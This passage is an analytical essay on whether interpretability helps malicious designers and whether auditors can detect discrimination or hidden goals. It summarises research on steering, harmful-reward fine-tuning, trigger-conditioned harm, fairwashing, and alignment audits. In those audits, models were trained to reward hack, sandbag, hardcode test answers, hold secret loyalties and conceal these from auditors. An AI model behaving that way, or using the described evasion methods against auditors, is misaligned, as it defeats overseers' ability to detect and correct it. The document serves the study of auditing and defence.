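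The simulation is only suggestive evidence. Its agents could see one another's tribe but not one another's reasons, which is a different kind of transparency from the kind that lets a designer edit an agent. It also had no discriminatory designer. Favouring one's own tribe was one of just four strategies available. Its success seems to depend largely on offspring growing up next to their parents, which makes neighbours likely to be relatives, whereas a loan agent has no tribe, neighbours or offspring.

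Discrimination can emerge when a group marker is visible and the process that shapes the agents happens to reward using it, and this finding may carry over. The lender's postcode rule arose in much the same way, from an input and a set of biased examples. A designer who wanted that outcome could supply both and train the agent without reading its reasons.

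## Would a malicious designer need interpretability?

The main objection to the argument is that a bad designer doesn't need interpretability. The lender in the loan example could discriminate without examining how the agent works. It could remove the postcode deduction and tell its staff to require 60 points instead of 50 from applicants in district B. Approvals there would fall from 60 to 36, the same as with a ten-point deduction. The lender could also train the agent on the decisions of its harshest loan officers, reward it for turning people away, or, if the agent is a language model, write the preference into its instructions. A designer controls the data, the reward, the instructions and the deployment whether or not anyone can read the agent's reasons.

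### The marginal-risk test

Estimating marginal risk requires knowing what the misuser could already do, what the technique adds, and what defences exist against each method. A technique that could do terrible harm has almost no marginal risk if an easier method does the same harm. Marginal risk can also be high for a weak technique if it gets past a defence that stops stronger ones.

The answer also depends on who is misusing the system. A one-line edit like the one to Vanderelst and Winfield's robot helps an intruder more than a manufacturer. A customer who uses a model only through a company's interface usually can't access its activations, so even effective steering adds nothing to what that customer can do.

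Researchers seldom apply the test in any detail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a better way to label the features of sparse autoencoders, which makes steering with them more effective. They acknowledge that someone could use this to bring out dangerous capabilities in open models, but consider the added risk insignificant compared with standard fine-tuning. They give this judgement in one sentence and did not measure misuse. Other researchers have since compared the rival methods closely enough to partly check this judgement.

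### Changing the instructions

A company that deploys a language model usually gives it a *system prompt*, instructions included at the start of every conversation. Anyone who can edit this text can change the model's behaviour in minutes, without retraining the model or knowing how it works internally.

This happened to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version that replies to users on X, according to a company statement quoted by Neowin (2025). For several hours afterward, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

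xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" but did not say who had made it. The person had got around the company's existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

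After the May change, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the prompt change was responsible, though the company later said it was. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the changes were unauthorized. Either way, whoever made them was a designer and needed only the ability to edit a text file.

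The May change came to light because it was clumsy. If Grok had made the same claims only when somebody asked about South Africa, users would have had less reason to suspect an edit. Publishing the system prompt should make a subtler edit like that easier to catch, if the published text is the one in use. But publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal a steering vector or a round of fine-tuning, so steering could add some risk even if it worked no better than a prompt.

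### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of how well different methods make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. The researchers took 500 concepts from a published list of autoencoder features and tried to steer two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, towards each one. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on example answers that contained the concept.

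A language model then judged every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the user's request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for making a model write fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge while ignoring the question.

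| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | Weights or a trained add-on | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | Activations | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.165 |

The fourth method is the steering vector v described earlier, which scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Prompting also improved greatly with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to nearly 1.1 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did not. If that pattern continues, prompting would be even harder to beat on the much larger models that companies sell, but the experiment covered only these two models.

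Later work has changed the ranking. In *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), the best steering method outscored prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. Heyman and Vandeputte noticed that a prompt strongly changes the activations for some words and hardly affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They trained a steering module to imitate the prompt's effect. The resulting answers expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted answers did, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the question.

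This result is less useful to a malicious designer than it looks, because the method learns from prompts that already produce the behaviour, and a designer who has such a prompt could just use it. The main advantage would be that the finished module works without the prompt, so there would be no incriminating text to leak.

Jørgensen and Hansen's better labels also raised the scores of autoencoder features. On some topics the features scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, but they still scored below prompting. The researchers describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so in a product.

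Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026) found that whether steering or prompting works better depends on the behaviour. Their method removes from a steering vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, such as a common topic or writing style. On AxBench, it still scored only 0.78 on a Llama model, compared with 0.97 for prompting. But on a test of truthful and informative answers, it scored 80.3 out of 100 on the same model, compared with 58.7 for prompting. It also did better than prompting at producing emotions and personality traits. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction.

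AxBench's concepts are mostly harmless, and a safety-trained model might refuse an instruction to do harm. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this indirectly by steering three small open models to be evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Prompting alone produced average trait scores of 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 out of 100. Persona vectors built from a difference of averages reached only about 29 to 35 when the answers had to be as coherent as the prompted ones. Newer models may refuse more often, but these results give little support to the idea that a malicious designer needs to manipulate a model's internals to make it behave badly.

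### Supplying a harmful reward

Some companies now sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and the *reward function*, the program that scores the model's answers. The provider generates the answers, sends them to the customer for scoring, and updates the model to earn higher scores. In *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters posed as a customer whose reward function preferred harmful answers. For as little as $20, they removed most of an open model's resistance to harmful requests. The customer never has to see or understand the model's weights or activations.

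The provider can't read the customer's reward function but can test it. Huang and colleagues propose that the provider slip some plainly harmful answers in among the model's own and compare the average scores:

difference = average reward for planted answers − average reward for the model's answers

If the planted answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and the model's own answers 0.3, the difference is 0.6. A positive difference suggests that the customer is rewarding harm, so the provider reverses the rewards to make training discourage it. Customers who know about the test could try to spot the planted answers and mark them down. Huang and colleagues report that this did not defeat the defence, because the customer also marked down some of the model's own harmful answers by mistake, which spoiled the harmful training.

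The defence works only if the provider can recognise the harm in advance. A reward function that rewarded slightly stricter decisions for applicants from district B might pass, since no single refusal would look harmful. To catch it, the provider would have to submit pairs of applications that differed only in the district and compare the scores. If the designer trains the agent on their own computers, there is no provider to run this test.

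A customer can't be sure what a bad reward will do, because the result depends on the training conditions. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models on conversations with simulated users. Half the users gave higher rewards when the model told them what they wanted to hear, for example that smoking was a sensible way to stay thin, and the other half preferred sound advice. Some models learned to encourage harmful choices mainly when talking to users who rewarded it. They identified these users from a description of their character or from the way they wrote.

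Reward alone can therefore teach a model to discriminate against one kind of person, without anyone identifying the cue it uses. Writing style, like a postcode, can be a proxy for a group.

Larger models were less harmful when acting as a life coach (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more harmful when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). Most safety tests given before training did not predict the outcome, and BBQ, the bias test Anthropic used in its steering experiment, was almost uninformative. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model keeps some protection against becoming harmful when it learns only from its own answers, because a well-behaved model rarely produces the harmful answers that would be rewarded. Training on answers from other sources bypasses this protection.

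Developers can try to give a model firmer values before someone trains it to do harm, but this seems only to delay the harmful behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased in one unusual style and for refusing them otherwise. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests in that style, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution training. By the end, the two rates were about equal.

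The model without the constitution still refused nearly all ordinarily phrased harmful requests, so an inspector who tried only those would have found hardly any change. A designer can therefore use rewards alone to make bad behaviour depend on a trigger, though Khursheed and colleagues also observed some harmful answers to requests in a style they had not used in training.

### The routes side by side

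The table compares the routes for a designer who already has the access each one requires.

| Route | Cost and skill | Precision | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rule | Minutes, no technical skill | Exact for any group the designer can identify | Staff who apply the rule |
| System prompt | Minutes, no technical skill | Good, but careless wording affects other answers | Users, and anyone who reads the prompt |
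| Training examples | Examples, computing time and some skill | Uncertain, since bad behaviour can spread | Anyone who checks the data or tests the model |
| Reward function | As little as $20 through a service, plus some programming | Can target one style of request or kind of user | A provider that tests the reward |
| Steering vector | Few examples, but skill in choosing layer and strength | Adjustable, with side effects | Anyone who inspects the running software |
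| Edit to a legible agent | Seconds, if the concepts have clear names | Exact for the named concept | Anyone who compares versions |

The spread mentioned under training examples is emergent misalignment, a nuisance for a designer who wants the model to look normal.

Only the last route requires an interpretable agent. That route is faster and more exact than retraining, but the lender's rule about 60 points is just as fast and exact, and it needs no access to the agent. Editing the agent's internals would mainly help the lender hide the policy from its own staff. Steering requires access to activations, but the designer doesn't have to understand them. So for a language model, most of what a bad designer can do comes from access, and interpretability adds relatively little.

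### Side effects, precision and diagnosis

Defenders of the argument can reply that a malicious designer who doesn't need interpretability might still benefit from it. It might reduce side effects, allow more precise changes, or show which existing flaw to exploit.

The claim about side effects has the most direct evidence, and most of that evidence is against it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models from AxBench. They measured how strongly each method expressed a concept, then averaged the damage across eleven other measures, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall, not even Heyman and Vandeputte's, which beats prompting on AxBench. Stronger steering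 generally had larger side effects.

Steering also transferred to other languages less well than prompting did. When Yang and colleagues tested the smaller model on requests in four other languages, prompting kept all of its improvement in the AxBench score, while steering with the difference of averages kept 46%. A designer who steered an English-speaking chatbot might find that its answers in Korean were noticeably poor.

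The average hides some variation, since individual steering methods beat prompting on particular measures. A malicious designer would care most about the side effects that might expose the change. But on the evidence from these two models, prompting is usually at least as good as steering at pushing a model towards biased output while keeping it fluent, whereas *Steering Without Breaking* claimed that an adversary could do this in ways that prompting can't.

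The claim that interpretability offers a malicious designer precision has better support, though mostly from work on repairing models. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, editing the models' internals removed most of a bias that written instructions not to discriminate had failed to prevent. But such a bias is easier for a designer to produce than to remove, since asking for the top 10% of candidates helped to bring it out.

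Steering can also be harder for users to undo than instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained models to avoid a concept by changing either their activations or their weights. The suppression held up against user prompts designed to break it, while suppression by instruction did not. A company could use this to stop customers from talking a model out of its safeguards, or to keep the model from mentioning a product's dangers however customers asked. Fine-tuning may be similarly hard to undo, so even this advantage may not be unique to steering.

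For a designer who wants to exploit an existing flaw, the most plausible benefit of interpretability is help in diagnosing it. Detecting concepts was the strongest task for internal methods in AxBench. The difference of averages scored 0.942 at telling text that contained a concept from text that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Asking a language model whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and the standard autoencoder features scored only 0.695. Recognising a concept in a passage is also much easier than discovering that an agent depends on something it shouldn't.

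The Pong agents are a real example of diagnosis, since researchers found a clue in a decision tree to a flaw that the scores did not show. Other flaws can be found without looking inside the model. Any employer could find the hiring models' bias about colleges by changing the résumés and counting the interviews. A discriminatory designer would gain most from interpretability when the outputs look fair but the internals do not, as in the credit model studied in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Ordinary testing might never reveal that there was a bias to strengthen.

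These cases suggest that diagnosis could help a bad designer, but they don't measure how much. A direct test would give two groups the same flawed agent, let only one group read the agent's internals, and compare how long each took to find an exploitable weakness.

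## Can an explanation hide discrimination from an auditor?

Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces its readable formula with a neural network, and rejected applicants from district B complain. A regulator sends an auditor, but the lender refuses to hand over the network because it is a trade secret. Instead, the lender offers a short list of rules that it claims summarise how the network decides, none of which mentions the district.

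Even if this explanation is right about most applicants, it is weak evidence because the lender chose it from many alternatives. Many simple models can imitate an opaque one about equally well but make mistakes on different people. Researchers call such a group of models a *Rashomon set*. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company can produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair, a practice they call "fairwashing".

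### How 95% agreement can miss a group difference

The usual measure of how well a simple model imitates an opaque one is *fidelity*:

fidelity = cases where both give the same answer ÷ all cases

In this invented example, each district has 100 applicants:

| | District A | District B | Ratio between districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Lender's rules approve | 60 | 55 | 0.92 |
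| Both give the same answer | 100 | 90 | |

The rules agree with the network on 190 of the 200 applicants, so their fidelity is 95%. In all ten disagreements, the network refused an applicant from district B whom the rules would have approved. The network's disparate impact ratio is below the common threshold of 0.8, but the ratio for the rules is well above it.

Smaller groups are easier to overlook. If only 20 of the 200 applicants lived in district B, the explanation could differ from the model's decisions for ten of them, half the group, and still have 95% fidelity.

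Honest explanations understate discrimination too. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved this for explanations that are equally accurate for both groups:

understatement = real gap × (1 + F − T)

T is the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also approves, and F is the share of its refusals that the explanation wrongly approves. The real gap between the two districts' approval rates in the table is 15 percentage points. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 in both districts, an explanation made in good faith would understate the gap by 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 points and show 13.5. The understatement disappears only in trivial cases, such as when the explanation copies the model perfectly. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation that understates the gap was designed to deceive.

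### Comparing fidelity across groups

Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem in the table, since the rules match the network on 100% of applicants in district A and 90% in district B. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a test on this idea. People who suspect discrimination give the auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor runs the same data through the company's explanation and calculates T and F for each group. In the table, T is 1 in both districts, but F is 0 in district A and 10 ÷ 55, or 0.18, in district B. The test combines the differences between groups into one number, which is 0 when the groups' rates are identical, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

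The auditor doesn't need access to the company's model, because the people who received the decisions can supply them. But the auditor must know which group each person belongs to, and some of those people must have been approved. If only rejected applicants complain, the auditor has no approvals from which to calculate T.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of opaque model and two kinds of simple explanation, using data on criminal reoffending, income and bank marketing. The test's score rose as the explanations made the models look fairer. In one case, halving the gap shown in the explanation quadrupled the score.

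They also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to stay under the threshold. One model trained on the reoffending data had a real gap of 21.4 percentage points. With the threshold at 0.2, an explanation could show no gap and still pass the test. With the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half of the discrimination, but the visible gap was large enough to justify further questions.

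But a low threshold produces false alarms. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that ordinary explanation methods had fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups on four common datasets, even though nobody was trying to deceive. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% lower than the average. An alarm therefore shows that an explanation is less faithful to the model for one group, which is worth correcting whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this.

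An auditor who has the real decisions and knows everyone's group can also find the 15-point gap by counting approvals, without using any explanation. If the people who came forward are fairly typical applicants, this count is better evidence of discrimination than anything the lender supplies. The fidelity test then only helps the auditor decide whether to trust the lender's account of *why* the gap exists.

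### Checking an explanation against the model's predictions

Some explanations list how much each input mattered to one decision, rather than imitating the whole model. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that her income counted most, her debts second and her age hardly at all. Different tools often produce different lists for the same decision, so an auditor needs a way to tell which list is right.

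One older method changes the inputs that supposedly matter and measures how much the model's output changes. This can mislead because the changed inputs may describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's behaviour on such cases may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues use only real cases in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). Their method, AXE, takes the input that an explanation ranks highest for one person and finds the other people most similar on that input alone. It then predicts the model's decision about that person from its decisions about those neighbours. AXE repeats this for everyone, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

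Suppose a model approves men and refuses women, but the explanation given for its decisions is income. A woman's neighbours by income will include both men and women, so the model's decisions about them will often wrongly predict its decision about her. Her neighbours by gender are all women, and since the model refused them all, they correctly predict her refusal.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, which scores explanations, on ten models that decided by gender or race but caused standard explanation tools to name a harmless input instead. The data concerned credit, reoffending and crime rates. AXE gave explanations that named the true input scores between 0.955 and 1, and those that named the harmless input scores between 0.68 and 0.77, so it ranked the true explanation higher for all ten models. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed to do this, one for three of the models and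 the other for seven.

That result is clear, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. Each model relied on a single protected characteristic, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, with one important input in each. A proxy would be harder to catch. If nearly everyone in district B belongs to one ethnic group, explanations based on district and those based on ethnicity will score almost the same. The auditor also needs data on the protected characteristic, which many companies don't collect. The decoys still scored about 0.7, so a middling score means little unless the auditor can compare it with a rival explanation's score.

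AXE works on tables of data, but language-model agents often explain themselves in prose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Turpin and colleagues that used BBQ, the bias test mentioned earlier. In that study, models frequently gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotyped feature that had influenced the answers. An auditor who reads only the agent's stated reasons could miss the discrimination even if the company hasn't tampered with anything.

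### Picking one true explanation out of several

An explanation can be true and still mislead. Many lenders give *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a rejected loan applicant. The lender correctly tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, but doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

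A lender's procedure generates several counterfactuals and ranks them by some rule, such as fewest changes first. Hinns and colleagues define *cherry-picking* as reporting any counterfactual other than the top-ranked one. Alice's lender preferred counterfactuals with fewer changes, so it should have reported the one about gender, which changes one thing instead of two.

Hinns and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could notice this, given three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the random settings and the stated ranking rule, and can rerun everything. They tested this level on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, with an imaginary company that avoided explanations mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule favoured the smallest overall change, the auditor could see that some reported explanations were not the best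 available. When the rule favoured the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Many counterfactuals tie under this rule because they change the same number of features, so the company can choose among them.

The difference between 10 and 100 cases matters a great deal when planning an audit. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 will miss all of them about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43), while a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one. With full access, a larger audit can therefore catch this kind of cherry-picking, provided that the company chose its ranking rule before it saw the explanations.

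An auditor with only partial access is much worse off. Many tools search for counterfactuals partly at random, so an auditor who doesn't know the random settings can't tell whether the designer selected a counterfactual or the search produced it by chance. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations scored better on the usual measure of quality.

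An auditor who has only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking. The one narrow exception is when the explanations contradict the claimed type of model. Suppose a bank claims to use a scorecard that adds up points, and rejected applicants pool their explanations. Together, these imply that the bank approves one gender only at incomes above €50,000 and the other only at incomes below it. No scorecard that just adds points for income and gender can produce this pattern, so the bank's claim must be false.

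The experiments used one dataset and one family of explanation tools, so the rates will differ elsewhere. But the same difficulty arises wherever many explanations are valid, as they are for most models. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries agree in advance on the ranking rule, the random settings and the amount of computing for each field, and that companies be required to follow them. Even then, an auditor who reruns the declared procedure can confirm only that it could have produced the explanation, and can't rule out that the company made other runs and discarded them.

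### What the auditor knows independently

So far the auditor has relied on the model's answers being genuine. But a company that recognises the auditor's questions might answer them differently from its customers' questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies whether an auditor can detect this using a dataset of cases whose correct answers are already known. In lending, these could be other banks' past loans, with a record of who repaid.

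The auditor queries the company's model on these cases and checks whether approval rates are similar across groups and whether the answers match the known outcomes about as well as a competent model's would. A company that changes some answers to hide discrimination will probably make more errors, and too many errors suggest manipulation.

The auditor has to keep the dataset private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always pass both checks if it knows the auditor's benchmark and some set of answers is both fair and plausible. They make the same criticism of the test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, since a company knows how its own model answers. Public benchmarks are convenient and make audits easy to repeat, but they are a poor choice when the company may be dishonest.

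A private dataset doesn't always help. If its known outcomes are exactly equal across groups, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation, because an accurate model would also give fair-looking answers. The method also assumes that an unmanipulated model is always accurate enough to pass. A lender that sincerely equalised its approval rates, and lost some accuracy by doing so, might fail the second check and be wrongly suspected of manipulation.

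Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much discrimination a company could hide, using census data on employment in Minnesota to compare racial groups and photographs of celebrities to compare men and women. Companies could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in most cases was the whole gap. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in one of the four settings, recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. In the other three, which included both models trained on the employment data, a company could always hide some of the gap.

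The difficulty of the task explains the difference. Nearly everyone agrees on who is smiling, so good models make few errors and even a few altered answers stand out. Whether somebody has a job is hard to predict from age and education, so even a good model makes many errors, and altered answers are hard to spot among them. Loan repayment is probably closer to employment than to smiling in this respect, which would make altered answers harder to detect when auditing lenders. However, the experiments assumed the worst case for an auditor, in which the company receives all the questions at once and knows that they come from an auditor.

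### Data the company did not select

Auditing is harder if the company supplies the cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines audits in which the company picks a sample of its own data and the auditor runs statistical tests to check whether the sample resembles the full dataset. A sample can pass these tests and still make the disparate impact ratio look better than it is.

An auditor can get the data from somewhere other than the company. Rejected and successful applicants can supply their own records, as in the test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, but people who feel wronged are more likely to come forward, so those who do may not resemble those who don't. An auditor can also put questions to the service one at a time, as an ordinary customer would. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that this makes manipulation harder, because the company has to answer each question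 before seeing the next, and the auditor can choose each new question based on the last answer. This works only while the company can't tell the auditor from a customer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulators generally have to give notice of an audit, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

Independent data has exposed problems before. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In one, outsiders found inconsistencies in data that Meta had given researchers. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effect on political polarisation. Neither case proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but researchers who had only the supplied data, or only data from the study period, could not have noticed these problems.

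### Models that are readable by construction

Most of these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods, which explain a model from the outside, are "structurally incapable" of certifying that it reasons fairly. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but it counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. Approval rates would not reveal this, and they argue that no post-hoc method can rule it out without assumptions about cause and effect.

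The original loan agent, which adds and subtracts points, avoids the problem because its formula is the explanation. Fidelity is therefore 100% for every group, and the lender has no second model to choose. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this approach requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses the model, which a discriminatory designer would withhold unless a regulator insisted.

Even an auditor who can recognise the proxies in the formula may miss discrimination elsewhere. If a separate program calculates the "repayment points", that program could contain the discrimination. Most importantly, the formula the auditor reads may not be the one used to make decisions about customers.

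Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the two could differ. They imagine an auditor who checks a limited number of decisions, after which the company may use any model that gives the same answers on those cases. The gap between the groups can then grow by at least:

(N − m) ÷ s

N is the number of decisions the company could change to widen the gap, m is the number of decisions the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose the audited model approves 60 of 100 applicants in district A and 54 of 100 in district B. The company could widen the gap by approving the 40 applicants the model refused in A and refusing the 54 it approved in B, so N is 94. If the auditor checks 50 decisions, the gap can grow by (94 − 50) ÷ 100, or 44 percentage points, from 6 to 50. It can grow this much even if the auditor picks the 50 most useful people to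 check.

The calculation assumes a company that wants the widest possible gap and has a model flexible enough to treat every unchecked person differently. In tests with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps than the formula allows. Larger audits narrowed the gaps but didn't eliminate them, and checking people near the line between approval and refusal worked better than checking at random.

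A published formula lets outsiders check a lender's decisions in a way that an opaque model does not. Any applicant who knows her entries can add up her points and compare the total with the decision. If the lender's staff secretly required 60 points in district B, as in the previous section, a refused applicant with 55 points could discover this herself, though the formula alone would not reveal it. The check depends on applicants knowing their entries, being able to do the sum and telling someone when the total doesn't match the decision.

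Cryptography could help auditors check a company's model without the company publishing it. In *FairProof* (2024), the company first commits to a model, which prevents it from swapping the model later but keeps the model secret. It then uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, calculations that convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that it computed its fairness certificate correctly and that the same model made every prediction. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a scheme that also aims to stop a company from using one model for the auditor and another for its clients.

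*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviews several of these proof schemes and finds that the fairness check means little if the company chooses the data for it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that the technology is intrusive and restrictive, and that companies have yet to adopt it. A proof about the model also doesn't cover what people do with its output, such as the staff's stricter rule for district B.

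## Can outside inspection find what a designer put in?

A company can pass a fairness audit even if it has built something into its agent that the auditor didn't look for. Delfosse and colleagues expected people to notice misuse of their game-playing agents because the agents can be inspected. That requires someone other than the designer to inspect them, with enough access and a method that can find what the designer put in.

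Anyone who reads the loan agent's formula will see the deduction for district B. Most experiments on finding hidden purposes use language models, which are much harder to read than a formula or a decision tree. Inspectors of a legible agent should therefore do better than the inspectors in those experiments.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained a model to *reward hack*, or earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this goal. Teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model with different kinds of access.

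According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found a model's hidden goal. Sparse autoencoders could recover the goal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. So outsiders can find a hidden goal, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The teams also knew there was something to find. A real auditor doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking.

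The auditors did worse in another game that year. Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave them models that deliberately did badly on tests, much like the hypothetical Pong agent that loses certain matches on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that *black-box* access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, was not enough to identify these models. *White-box* access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals.

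Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

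Repetition helps because different attempts follow different leads. At a 13% success rate per attempt, five independent attempts would include at least one success about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Whoever pools the results still has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

Anthropic also uses these agents to help audit its own models, including Claude 4, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Such an audit could catch an accident or a dishonest employee, but it doesn't protect against the company itself.

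### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some make up citations about AI safety, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. This last behaviour has the same form as discrimination, since the model treats people differently depending on who they are.

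The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained separate copies of each version not to confess, one with each of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true.

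The agent could always chat with the model. These are its success rates with some of the extra tools:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
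| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful set-ups were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The white-box tools were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering hurt performance because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

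Internal evidence sometimes helped. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about particular laws. But two of the black-box methods did better, with 15 successes each.

No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This worked in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on the models with the weaker training against confession.

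Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A designer with something to hide controls the training and would presumably choose the kind that auditors find hardest.

These rates may underestimate what white-box tools can do. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such problems, but the agent investigating the model kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

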